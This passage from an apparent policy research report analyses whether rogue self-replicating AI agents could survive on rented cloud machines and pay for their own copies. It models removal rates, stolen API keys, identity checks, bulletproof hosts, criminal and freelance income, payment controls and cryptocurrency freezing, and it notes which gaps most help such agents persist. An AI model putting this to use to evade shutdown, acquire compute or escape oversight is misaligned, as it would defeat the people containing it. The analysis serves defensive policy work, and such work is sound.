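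Free trials would probably contribute little to a population of AI agents. The machines they provide are usually too small to run a capable model, and the trial ends after a set time or amount of use. These machines could still host the harness of an agent whose model runs elsewhere, as the weaker machines in the Toronto worm experiment did.

### Stolen accounts and stolen access to AI

Checking new customers' identities doesn't help when someone breaks into an existing customer's account, because the provider has already verified the real owner, who also pays the bill. The same applies to AI services, where a customer's software uses a secret code called an API key to access a model. Anyone who obtains the key can use the model at the customer's expense.

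Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers misuse of its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026, reports that some criminal groups now steal only these keys and sell them through brokers to unauthorised resellers. Anthropic says a stolen key is valuable because a criminal can sell it, use it for computing power at someone else's expense, and avoid being identified, since the activity appears to come from the key's owner.

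Several cases in the report give an idea of how long such access lasts:

- Criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.
- A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties and media entirely on stolen keys.
- A Russian-speaking group took keys for several AI services from one AI company, then attacked about 30 other AI companies in roughly four days. It was trying to reach an unreleased Claude model but failed.

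In these cases, criminals had stolen the keys from Anthropic's customers. Anthropic says the criminals did not break into its own systems. The durations come from a few notable cases and may be longer than usual. In the activist's case, the campaign used many keys, so the month does not measure how long any one key worked.

Microsoft sued over a similar scheme in a case that became public in January 2025. It accused a group of using keys stolen from customers to access its Azure OpenAI service, and of selling that access to people who used it to make harmful images. A court let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. The following month, Microsoft named four people in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam whom it held responsible.

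A lawsuit can stop the people behind such a scheme, but it takes much longer than cancelling the stolen key. Cancellation immediately stops every copy of the agent that relies on that key alone. The customer is often best placed to notice the theft, because it causes unexpected charges, so the removal rate depends partly on how often customers check their bills.

### What a model provider can detect

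A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can see the requests users send to it, which a cloud provider usually can't. Anthropic was able to identify suspicious accounts and also describe what their users were trying to do.

For example, it identified a group of Chinese-speaking operators who had targeted roughly 50 organisations. It concluded that they probably lived in Changsha, that two were undergraduates, and that one was interviewing for a job at a security company. It found that one of their automated projects had found more than a dozen possible new security holes in one month. In another case, it linked a Russian espionage group to an operation against more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe.

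Anthropic says it disrupted all the operations in the report, improved its safeguards, and shared information with authorities and other companies where appropriate. It banned the accounts it associated with the Changsha group and with ShinyHunters. Nearly all the misuse involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The only misuse it found on its more powerful Fable and Mythos models was one case of illicit distillation, in which someone uses a model's output to train another.

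However, the report is better evidence of what Anthropic can find than of how quickly it does so. By the time it acted, some attackers had done serious damage. One ShinyHunters affiliate had taken data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software company, and another had gone from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable, so we can't use them to estimate what share of misuse it misses.

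The same kind of monitoring could catch a closed model setting up copies of an open-weight one, as Claude did in the experiments by Air and colleagues. Closing the account would prevent further copies but wouldn't affect those already running.

An agent that runs an open-weight model itself doesn't have to send its requests to a model company, which could otherwise monitor them. If the agent rents its machine, the cloud provider can shut the machine down but normally can't see what the agent is doing.

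This limit will matter more as open-weight models catch up with the best closed ones. For now, someone who loses access to the best closed models has to use a weaker one, which would lower b.

### The proposed US identity checks

The US government has proposed know-your-customer checks for companies that rent out computing power. President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to draft such a rule in January 2021, and the department published its proposal three years later. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) explains that foreign attackers are hard for the government to track because they rent American machines, use them and quickly move on to new ones. Some rent through foreign resellers, who may not record who their customers are.

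The Department of Commerce's proposed rule would require an American cloud provider to verify a foreign customer's identity before opening an account, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*). The provider would collect the customer's name, address, email address, phone number, means of payment and the IP addresses from which they use the service. For a company, it would also have to identify anyone who owns at least 25% or exercises substantial control. It would keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last used.

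The rule would cover free trials, and providers would have to make sure their foreign resellers did the same checks. The Commerce Department could also restrict or ban accounts for particular foreign customers or customers in countries where abuse was common. Providers would have to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. Once a provider established that a customer and its owners were American, the rule would no longer apply to that account.

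The proposal had not become law by March 2025, the date of the copy in AGORA's database. By then, President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order on AI that was the basis for the reports on model training. The identity checks were based on a 2021 executive order that Trump had issued himself.

#### The November 2026 rule on remote access

A different US rule on rented computing power took effect on 19 November 2026, as part of the export controls that limit sales of advanced chips to China and some other countries. These controls had let data centres elsewhere rent those chips to customers in the restricted countries, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule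 as a way to close this gap.

The rule requires a supplier to get a licence before supplying advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The same applies to companies whose ultimate parent is based there. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

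Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance" (a measure of chip capacity), or about 760 Nvidia H100 cards. The rule gives some data centres a reason to find out where their largest customers are based, but it isn't a general identity check. A copy of an agent that rented a single card would be far below the threshold.

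### The case for checking customers

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, argued for such checks a few months before the US proposal. Their main aim was to let the government know who was developing the most powerful AI models and to keep foreign militaries from using American chips. They also considered an AI model that behaves like a worm and seeks more computing power, for example to copy itself. They argued that providers should make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity, so that a rogue AI system couldn't rent machines by itself.

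In a later paper, Heim, Egan and colleagues described how providers could help enforce AI rules more broadly. Providers could record how much computing power each customer used, check customers' statements about their work and cut off those who broke the rules. The records would also help investigators after an incident. If an agent had rented machines under one identity, investigators could use that identity to find its other accounts and close them together.

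However, Egan and Heim's proposed scheme would miss nearly all self-propagating agents. Its full checks would apply only to customers who used about as much computing power as it took to train a model like GPT-4, which they estimated to cost $50 million. An agent running a thousand copies on one account, each on a graphics card rented for $3 an hour, would take almost two years to spend that much. The scheme also excluded computing power used to run models rather than train them, and an agent could copy itself without any training.

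As a possible remedy, they suggested combining their scheme with the rule that became the 2024 proposal. All foreign customers would then get a light check, and only the largest would get a detailed one. The light check is the one that would matter for an AI agent.

#### Cost

Egan and Heim expected their scheme to be cheap because it would affect only a few very large customers. That argument doesn't apply to checking everyone who rents a single graphics card. General checks can be very expensive in banking, which they used as their model. They cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $40.7 billion fighting financial crime in the United States in 2022, and $274.1 billion worldwide. Cloud providers have fewer customers and would do less, but they too would have to check many honest customers to find a few dishonest ones.

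Most respondents to an early version of the US plan in 2021 worried about the cost, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. They also reported that providers collected no standard set of information from new customers, though most asked for an email address and a means of payment. The 2024 proposal tries to limit the burden by letting each provider adapt its checks to its size and risks, and by exempting providers with a good enough programme against abuse.

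i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, objected that the proposal gave too little guidance on what such "risk-based" checks should involve. It also called the range of services covered incoherent, and wanted the government to support programmes vetted by the industry first. Another trade group, BSA, asked for changes as well, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *Software group urges Commerce Dept. to scope foreign reporting requirements* (2024).

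#### Privacy

Identity checks would give providers, and sometimes governments, more information about millions of people who have done nothing wrong. Heim and colleagues expect conflicts with foreign privacy laws. They note that the European Court of Justice has twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States, and suggest that a provider could instead report to the government of the allied country where the customer is based.

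They also want providers to rely on billing and usage data as far as possible, without looking at customers' work. This protects privacy, but a rogue agent remains hard to tell from an ordinary customer.

#### Would the checks work?

Some respondents in 2021 doubted that the checks would work at all, because skilled attackers would get around them. Anthropic's report gives this some support. The Russian-speaking group that attacked AI companies had also built up a stock of cryptocurrency exchange and online marketplace accounts that had passed automated identity checks.

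Identity checks can still slow an agent's spread. If they stopped half of its attempts to rent a machine, and each failed attempt took as long as a successful one, b would fall by half. In the example, a copy would then need 60 days to produce a successor instead of 30, and accounts would have to last twice as long for the population to grow.

Enforcement would matter as much as the wording of the rule. Egan and Heim point out that from 1972 to 1985, American banks largely ignored their duty to report large cash transactions, and regulators did little to enforce it. Reports rose sharply after a single $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston.

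#### Customers could move abroad

Strict checks in one country could send abusive customers to another. Both papers address this objection, and some respondents in 2021 warned that American companies would lose business. Egan and Heim argue that American rules would still have a wide reach, because US technology companies own most of the world's large data centres. In the longer run, they want an international body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force, which sets common standards against money laundering. Heim and colleagues add that the United States and its allies could make joining a condition of access to advanced chips.

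Even if customer checks only pushed abusers to providers that don't check, and so did nothing to reduce crime, they could still help contain an AI agent. If those providers have few machines with good graphics cards, the checks would reduce the maximum number of copies the agent could run. This benefit would shrink if models needed less powerful hardware.

### Hosts that ignore complaints

Some hosting companies, known as "bulletproof" hosts, make a business of not removing abusive customers. They ignore complaints and often refuse to cooperate with the police. McColo, which network operators disconnected in 2008, was an early example.

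Governments sanctioned several of these hosts in 2025. In February, the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia sanctioned Zservers, a Russian company whose customers included the ransomware group LockBit. The European Union sanctioned Stark Industries in May, and the United States sanctioned Aeza Group in July. In November, the three countries that had sanctioned Zservers also sanctioned Media Land, another Russian host.

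Sanctions make it illegal for people and companies in those countries to do business with the host. This can cut the host off from banks, suppliers and network operators, but it doesn't switch off any machines. At least two of the hosts seem to have kept going under other names. In November, the US Treasury also sanctioned Hypercore, a company registered in Britain, saying that Aeza had moved its network there. Security researchers found that Stark's network had also passed to new companies.

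In such cases customers may have to do little themselves, because their host handles the move. Many of the booters that police seized in 2022 and 2023 came back in a similar way. No one has published how many customers left the sanctioned hosts, so the overall effect on abuse is unknown.

Bulletproof hosts mainly rent out ordinary servers for purposes such as sending spam or controlling botnets, which don't require expensive graphics cards, so an AI agent would be a somewhat unusual customer. They also tend to charge more than ordinary hosts. But a copy of the agent that could afford a suitable machine there might keep it until it stopped paying or someone disconnected the host.

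### The gaps that matter most

A few providers that never remove anyone can matter more than many careful ones. In an invented example, each copy again produces a successor every 30 days. Careful providers remove a copy after 10 days on average and careless ones after 200, and 15% of all new copies start with a careless provider. The table shows R for this example and after three possible improvements.

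| Situation | Average lifetime | R |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 38.5 days | 1.28 |
| Careful providers remove copies twice as fast | 34.3 days | 1.14 |
| Careless providers remove copies twice as fast | 23.5 days | 0.78 |
| Half as many copies start with careless providers | 24.3 days | 0.81 |

Making the careful providers remove copies twice as fast wouldn't stop the population from growing, but either of the other changes would. Even if the careful providers removed every copy instantly, R would fall only to exactly 1. Copies would also accumulate with careless providers, where they last longest. In a roughly stable population with these lifetimes, careless providers would host nearly four-fifths of the running copies, even though only 15% started there.

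By this measure, hosts that ignore complaints are the most serious gap, because their customers can stay for years. These hosts offer few graphics cards, which limits the damage for now. If one of them began renting out many cards cheaply, the average removal rate could fall sharply even if nothing changed at Google, Microsoft or Amazon.

Careful providers could also have a serious gap in detection. A copy that rents one GPU, pays on time, runs an open-weight model and attacks nobody would give its provider almost no reason to investigate it. Even a provider with an excellent record against miners and spammers might be as slow to find it as a careless one. Identity checks on small customers would help most here, since they don't depend on noticing bad behaviour.

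Stolen accounts and keys probably matter less, because the owner has a reason to end the abuse. In the example, a copy that lost its access after three weeks, as the ShinyHunters affiliates did with their stolen key, would have an R of 0.7. Free trials matter least, since they expire on their own.

When one provider bans a customer, the others may not find out, so an agent with copies at five providers could lose all its machines at one and keep those at the other four. Egan and Heim suggest that providers share information about customers who try to get around the rules. They note that US competition law may limit this, although the authorities have said that well-designed sharing of cyber threat information is unlikely to be a problem.

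## Could an agent earn and spend enough money to pay for its own copies?

On rented machines, a copy's income affects both how long it lasts and how often it reproduces. A cloud provider has little reason to remove a copy that pays its bills and attacks nobody, but a copy that runs out of money loses its machine even if nobody has noticed it. A copy also needs savings before it can rent a machine for a successor.

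### What one copy must earn

Qwen3.6-27B, the open-weight model that copied itself across four countries, fits on one Nvidia H100 card. Renting an H100 in March 2026 cost an average of about $2.80 an hour across many cloud companies, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. *H100 Rental Price in September 2026* (Narahari, 2026), a guide from a company that rents out these cards, puts most single-card prices between $2 and $7 an hour.

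At $2.80 an hour, a copy has to earn $67.20 a day, or about $24,500 a year, to stay on its machine. At $2 it would need $48 a day, and at $7, $168. A model too large for one card costs much more to run. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists an Amazon machine with eight H100s at $47.757 an hour, or about $1,146 a day.

Several agents can share a GPU because inference software can handle many requests simultaneously. If ten agents shared one H100, each would need to earn only $6.72 a day to cover its share of the cost, but all ten would stop at once if the provider closed the account.

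In *We might be dropping the ball on autonomous replication*, a 2024 forum post, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie assumed that a graphics card costs $1 an hour and asked whether an AI could continuously earn that much by itself. If it could, Segerie expected something like exponential growth, probably followed by a plateau.

A copy that earned exactly its rent could stay on its machine but could never pay for a second one. No new copies would replace those that providers removed, so the population would shrink even though every copy covered its rent.

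To see how much more a copy needs, let y be its daily income, r its daily rent, S the cost of setting up a successor and L its average lifetime in days. The copy saves y − r each day, so it can pay for (y − r)/S successors per day. Over its lifetime, this gives:

R = L × (y − r) / S

R is above 1 only if y is greater than r + S/L, which means each copy has to cover its rent and save enough to replace itself before it disappears.

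Suppose a successor costs $1,000, covering deposits, failed attempts and the rent until it starts earning. The table shows what a copy on a $2.80 card would have to earn.

| Average lifetime | Daily income at which R = 1 |
|---|---|
| 10 days | $167 |
| 20 days | $117 |
| 60 days | $84 |
| 200 days | $72 |

A copy that earned $100 a day would save $32.80 a day, so it would need about 30 days to pay for a successor, the same as in the earlier example of a copy on rented servers.

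Changes in rent have a large effect on an agent whose income is close to the threshold. SemiAnalysis' H100 index stood at $6.62 an hour in the second half of 2023, or $159 a day, so a copy earning $100 a day could not have paid its rent. Prices then fell for two years, but SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour between October 2025 and March 2026. If the rent in the example rose by the same proportion, the copy would save only about $7 a day and need about 140 days to pay for a successor.

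In a shortage, an agent with money may still be unable to get machines. SemiAnalysis lists H100 GPUs available without a long-term contract as sold out from February to April 2026. An agent would have competed for them with AI companies that had far more to spend.

Competition between the copies could cause the plateau that Segerie expected. If they sell the same service or target the same victims, each new copy reduces the income of the others. The population stops growing when average income falls to r + S/L.

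### METR's 2024 analysis and the debate about it

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (November 2024) examines how a population of rogue agents might grow large. In its scenario, a capable model first gets beyond anyone's control, for example because its developer releases the weights or someone steals them. The agents then earn money, acquire processors, keep the authorities from shutting them down, and eventually become numerous enough to do serious harm.

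To illustrate criminal income, METR used business email compromise, a fraud in which criminals trick companies into sending them payments. It estimated that rogue agents with 5% of that market would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. At the rent in the example, every $100 million would pay for about 4,100 H100s for a year.

The 5% market share was an assumption, not a forecast. The agents would have to take business from human criminals, who can use the same AI models and already have ways to receive the money. The market could also shrink if companies became more careful as this kind of fraud increased.

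METR didn't think the agents would depend on cloud companies. It estimated that consumer gaming cards, which ordinary shops sell, made up about 10% of the computing power then available for inference. After speaking to experts, it concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their computer clusters from the authorities.

METR's analysis found no decisive barrier to large-scale rogue replication. But its authors disagreed about how large a rogue population was likely to become, and METR gave the threat lower priority than other threats.

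A reply to Segerie's post, published a few months before METR's analysis, explains why someone might consider other threats more urgent. It argues that rogue agents would operate at the fringes of society and constantly have to evade detection. To remain important, they would have to improve as quickly as the leading AI companies with far less computing power. If they began spending large amounts of money, they would also have to fool the police and everyone else who might notice. Meanwhile, people would be giving millions of other AI models access to sensitive work, and some of those might be misaligned too.

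According to the reply, replication was originally meant mainly as a benchmark, because it was easier to measure than other dangerous abilities and tended to appear alongside them. But people came to treat it as a major threat in its own right.

These arguments are stronger evidence that the agents could do only limited harm than that they would die out. A population could have an R above 1 on a few thousand neglected machines without ever catching up with an AI company.

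#### Stopping the crime or stopping the purchase

One side of the forum debate argued that defenders would find it hard to prevent an agent's crimes but relatively easy to stop it from paying for computing power. Fraud victims can be anywhere, but to spend the proceeds on good hardware, the agent has to deal with a much smaller number of companies. A larger population of copies would also be easier to notice.

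The other side answered that the world already has many untracked graphics cards, and that some companies rent them out after minimal checks. If the United States and its allies imposed strict controls, other countries might not follow. This side accepted, though, that governments could probably keep rogue agents away from most of the world's supply.

The two sides were partly talking about different quantities, the maximum population and R. Keeping agents away from most graphics cards would lower the maximum population. It would push R below 1 only if the remaining cards were so expensive or hard to find that copies could no longer replace themselves in time.

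#### Is a self-funding agent a point of no return?

Segerie gave a 60% probability that an agent fully able to adapt to avoid detection and shutdown would set off an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control. Even after defenders had removed every copy, people could share the model's weights and restart the agent.

People can keep an agent going by restarting it, but that doesn't make it self-sustaining. If R is 0.5, each released copy leads to only two copies on average, including itself, before its line dies out. Ten releases a month would produce about 20 copies a month. That would be a lasting nuisance, but its size would depend on how many people kept releasing the agent.

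### How much money is there in ransomware?

Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays. Many ransomware groups now also steal data and demand money not to publish it. Ransomware revenue is a useful benchmark for criminal income because victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, which leaves records that researchers can trace.

The tracing company Chainalysis estimates that ransomware victims paid $820 million in 2025, 8% less than the year before, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. The real total may not have fallen. Chainalysis later raised its 2024 estimate from $813 million to $892 million, and it says the 2025 figure could eventually exceed $900 million. TRM Labs, another tracing company, estimates 2025 payments at around $850 million, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to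 Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026).

Reports that US financial institutions filed with the government give a higher figure for 2023, $1.1 billion, up 77% from 2022. Payments fell in 2024, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Bank Security Act (BSA) Report for 2024 Finds Drop in Value* (2026).

More ransomware attacks did not bring in more money between 2024 and 2025, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%*. Fewer victims paid, but the median payment rose from $12,738 to $59,556, which kept the total almost level.

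Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that nearly 80% of the incidents the company handled between July and September 2026 ended without a payment. Victims who paid gave an average of $1,025,278 and a median of $400,000. The median is far above Chainalysis's, perhaps because companies that hire a specialist tend to be larger.

In *AI Replication*, Rohlf (2024) used an average ransom of about $5 million to argue that crime could earn an agent far more than honest work. Coveware's recent average is about a fifth of that, and it counts only victims who paid, so the average income per attack is much lower still.

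At $24,500 per card per year, all the ransomware payments of 2025 would have been enough to rent about 33,000 H100s for a year. A group of agents that took 5% of the money could have rented about 1,700. If copies lasted 60 days and each needed $84 a day to replace itself, that 5% would support about 1,300 copies.

That is small compared with the computing power of a large AI company, but it is more than 30 times what Zhou and Freeman estimated for a botnet of over two million TV boxes and similar devices. An agent with a modest share of one criminal market could therefore afford far more computing power than it would get from one of the largest known botnets.

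This calculation leaves out most of a criminal's expenses, such as buying access to victims' networks and laundering the proceeds. It also assumes that the agents could spend the money as soon as they received it. Reaching 1,300 copies would therefore be harder than the calculation implies.

### Could honest work pay the rent?

Rohlf thought an agent might also cover its costs through legitimate work such as writing, programming or finding security bugs for rewards. Most of this work pays too little for a person to live on, but a machine can do it day and night, and one large reward could cover several months of rent. Rohlf doubted this income would be enough to train new models.

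Current models do paid work far better than those of 2024. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

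If customers paid $200 for each project that met the standard and nothing for the rest, an agent with a 41.3% success rate would earn about $83 per attempt. It would need roughly one attempt a day to earn the $84 a day in the example. At a 2.5% success rate, it would earn $5 per attempt and need about 17 attempts a day.

The first of these agents could not run on a rented GPU, though, because Claude Fable 5.2 is a closed model. An open-weight model that fits on a single H100 would probably score much lower.

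The index also gives agents their projects, whereas an independent agent would have to find customers, persuade them to trust it, settle disputes and receive the money. Even at a 41.3% success rate, more than half of its customers would get work below a professional standard, and bad reviews would soon make it harder to find new customers. Freelance sites can also check their members' identities and withhold payment.

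Competition would also reduce what the agent could earn. A legitimate company could sell the same work using a better model, and it would have a legal identity and someone for customers to complain to. If many companies did this, prices would fall towards the cost of the computing power. The agent might still cover the rent on its own computing power, but it would have little left to pay for copies.

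#### Honest and criminal income compared

Crime may pay better, but it also gives victims and the police a reason to look for the agent. The formula for R shows how these effects can offset each other. With the same rent and cost of a successor as before, compare two invented agents:

| | Honest agent | Criminal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Income per day | $100 | $1,000 |
| Average lifetime | 200 days | 5 days |
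| R | 6.6 | 4.7 |
| Doubling time | 25 days | about 1 day |

The honest agent has the higher R because its copies last much longer. The criminal agent would grow much faster if money were its only limit, but it would be more sensitive to faster removal. If its copies lasted only one day, its R would fall just below 1.

The honest agent's main weakness would be its narrow margin. If payment controls blocked a third of its income, each copy would keep about $67 a day, slightly less than its rent. The criminal agent would still have far more than it needed.

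### What happened when banks cut off criminal merchants

Spammers who sold fake medicines and pirated software about 15 years ago also depended on payments that others could block. Their customers mostly paid by card, and a card payment goes from the customer's bank through a network such as Visa or Mastercard to the merchant's bank. Any of the three can refuse to handle it.

Few banks were willing to take such merchants. In 2011, researchers found that three banks handled payments for the goods advertised in over 95% of the spam they studied. In *Priceless* (2012), McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the earlier study, measured what happened when brand owners and card networks began to target the merchants' accounts. They repeatedly bought from 40 sales programmes over two years and recorded which bank received the money.

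Brand owners made their own test purchases and reported the merchants to the card networks. The networks then identified each merchant's bank and told it to act or risk a fine. In all but a few cases, the reported account disappeared within 30 days. Visa had also tightened its rules in June 2011, including by requiring banks that signed new contracts with high-risk online merchants to have at least $100 million in equity capital.

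The table shows what happened to the next purchase from a programme after one of its accounts went out of use.

| Next purchase | Accounts without a complaint (185) | Accounts with a complaint (48) |
|---|---|---|
| Went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

Complaints forced merchants to change banks more often. They had much less effect on whether merchants could continue at all, since the last two figures differ by only three percentage points. McCoy and colleagues still considered the complaints effective, partly because moving to a new bank was expensive. Banks typically held back 10% of a high-risk merchant's revenue for 90 to 180 days to cover refunds and fines. A merchant who lost an account could also lose this money, sometimes more than $1 million, and finding a new bank could take weeks.

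Complaints worked much better against sellers of pirated software than against pharmacies. After complaints, 38% of the software sellers' accounts had no working successor, compared with 13% for pharmacies. The software group included only 16 accounts, but other evidence supports this result. One programme told its advertisers in November 2011 that it was closing until it found a new bank, and a forum member wrote soon afterwards that all such programmes had closed.

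McCoy and colleagues attribute this to persistence. The campaign against software sellers covered every programme and went after each new account as soon as it appeared, so even banks that specialised in risky merchants had no reason to accept the sellers. The pharmacies were more numerous and more profitable, and the complaints against them were less thorough. Some treated new customers with suspicion to keep investigators out, but this also lost them sales. One advertiser said only about 10% of orders were going through.

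#### Attack-for-hire services

Payment controls also hurt the booters. *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015) describes an effort in which PayPal limited their accounts. Some closed and blamed the loss of their money. Most of the others added Bitcoin or another payment method, but by all accounts those that couldn't take cards directly lost customers.

Many kept opening new PayPal accounts even after losing the money in earlier ones. The researchers infer that the alternatives were worse, since there would otherwise have been little reason to take the risk.

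*Stress Testing the Booters* argues that payments from ordinary customers to criminals are easier to disrupt than payments between criminals, because ordinary customers give up if paying becomes inconvenient. An agent that sold services to the public would therefore be much more exposed to payment disruption than one that sold stolen data to criminals.

#### What this means for an agent

The holdback that banks used would substantially slow a low-income agent's copying, even if nobody suspected the agent. A copy earning $100 a day would receive only $90 at first, so its daily savings would fall from $32.80 to $22.80, and it would take about 44 days instead of 30 to pay for a successor. This would lower b by about 30% for as long as the bank held the money.

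The software campaign worked because companies with a strong interest in stopping the sales kept complaining. An honest agent would have no such opponents, so perhaps nobody would ever report it unless card networks or governments made banks look for accounts with no responsible person behind them.

An agent's spending is a second point of control. Even if it receives money from criminals in a form that nobody can block, it has to pay a cloud company, which can refuse suspicious payments. But as the experience with the banks shows, this would slow an agent down only if most companies with suitable hardware refused such payments.

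### Cryptocurrency tracing, freezing and sanctions

Cryptocurrency lets people send money without a bank, but Bitcoin payments are recorded on a public ledger, which is how researchers added up the income of mining botnets. If investigators link a payment to a crime, they can follow it to an exchange that converts cryptocurrency into ordinary money. The exchange may know who the customer is and can freeze the account.

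Some cryptocurrencies also have an issuer who can freeze funds. A stablecoin, for example, is a token that a company keeps at a fixed value, usually one US dollar. *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), from Chainalysis, notes that stablecoin issuers often freeze funds when they learn that criminals are using them. Tether has done this with funds linked to scams, terrorism and sanctions evasion. Bitcoin has no issuer who could do this, and ransomware groups still mostly use it.

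Criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), which uses Chainalysis data. Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion of it. These networks grew from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800 over a few years.

Thieves also stole more than $3.4 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, and about 59% of it went to North Korea (Garcia, 2025, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*). Chainalysis described the country as sophisticated and effective at laundering the proceeds. These thefts attracted the attention of governments and tracing companies around the world, so seeing stolen money move clearly doesn't guarantee that anyone can stop it.

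Even these totals are probably too low, because tracing companies report only what they can prove (Marrinan, 2026, *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity*). They are least likely to count money that nobody has connected to a crime, which would include an agent's honest earnings.

Renting H100s for 1,000 copies of an agent costs about $24.5 million a year, or 0.03% of the $82 billion. The total volume of payments would not expose the agents, though this doesn't mean they could launder money as well as experienced criminals.

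Sanctions have slowed some services that criminals use but have not reliably closed them. The United States sanctioned the Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex in April 2022, but it kept operating for almost three years. In March 2025, police in several countries seized its websites and servers, and Tether froze some of its funds. That August, the US Treasury sanctioned another exchange, Grinex, which it said Garantex's staff had created as a replacement. Bulletproof hosts also reappeared under new names after sanctions.

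The Garantex case suggests that seizures and freezes work faster than sanctions alone. If 1,000 copies of an agent shared one account, freezing it could leave all of them unable to pay their next bill, but if each copy had its own account, investigators would have to find the accounts one by one.

Confiscating savings would mainly lower b. A copy that lost half its savings before spending them would take twice as long to pay for a successor, which would halve R. A copy that also lost its rent money would soon lose its machine, so confiscating enough money would also raise d.

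Because the threat of arrest would not deter an AI agent, Rohlf favours measures that make crime less profitable over reliance on punishment.

In 2024, Rohlf considered autonomous replication extremely unlikely in the short to medium term, because no existing model could break into systems in real time or reliably generate its own income. The first reason no longer holds after the laboratory tests of 2026. The second has weakened as models have improved at freelance work, although no one has shown an agent supporting itself for long without human help.

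### Payment systems built for AI agents

Until recently, AI agents had to buy things through payment systems designed for people. That began to change in April 2025, when Visa and Mastercard both announced card services for agents. In May, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a standard that lets software pay for online services, typically in stablecoins. Google announced its Agent Payments Protocol in September and, in January 2026, a standard for agents that shop at online retailers.

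These companies designed their systems for agents that work on someone's behalf. With the card services, the agent spends from the account of a person or company that a bank has already identified. The customer can set limits and cancel the agent's access, and the bank can see when an agent made a purchase. A rogue agent would need a customer's permission or would have to misuse someone's account, and it would lose access once the customer or the bank noticed.

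Google's protocol also requires a record of what the user authorised the agent to buy. The record is mainly meant to settle disputes, for example if an agent orders the wrong product. It could also help a cloud company tell whether an agent has a responsible owner.

Stablecoin payments offer fewer chances to check who owns the money. A seller may receive a payment without knowing whether a person, a company or an independent agent sent it. The issuer can still freeze the coins, but it needs a reason to be suspicious, and an agent that did ordinary work and paid for ordinary computing might never give it one.

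Agent payments could also make rogue agents harder to notice. When few customers let software rent machines by itself, a provider can treat such a purchase as unusual. If millions of legitimate agents did the same every day, the purchase would no longer stand out. Copies might then last longer before anyone investigated them, which would lower the removal rate even if the new payment systems never handled stolen money.

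Providers could avoid renting powerful hardware to agents that pay for their own copies by accepting automated payments only if a verified person or company took responsibility for them. Most legitimate customers could easily meet this condition because their agents already have an owner. The rule would be much less effective if even a few providers with many graphics cards ignored it.
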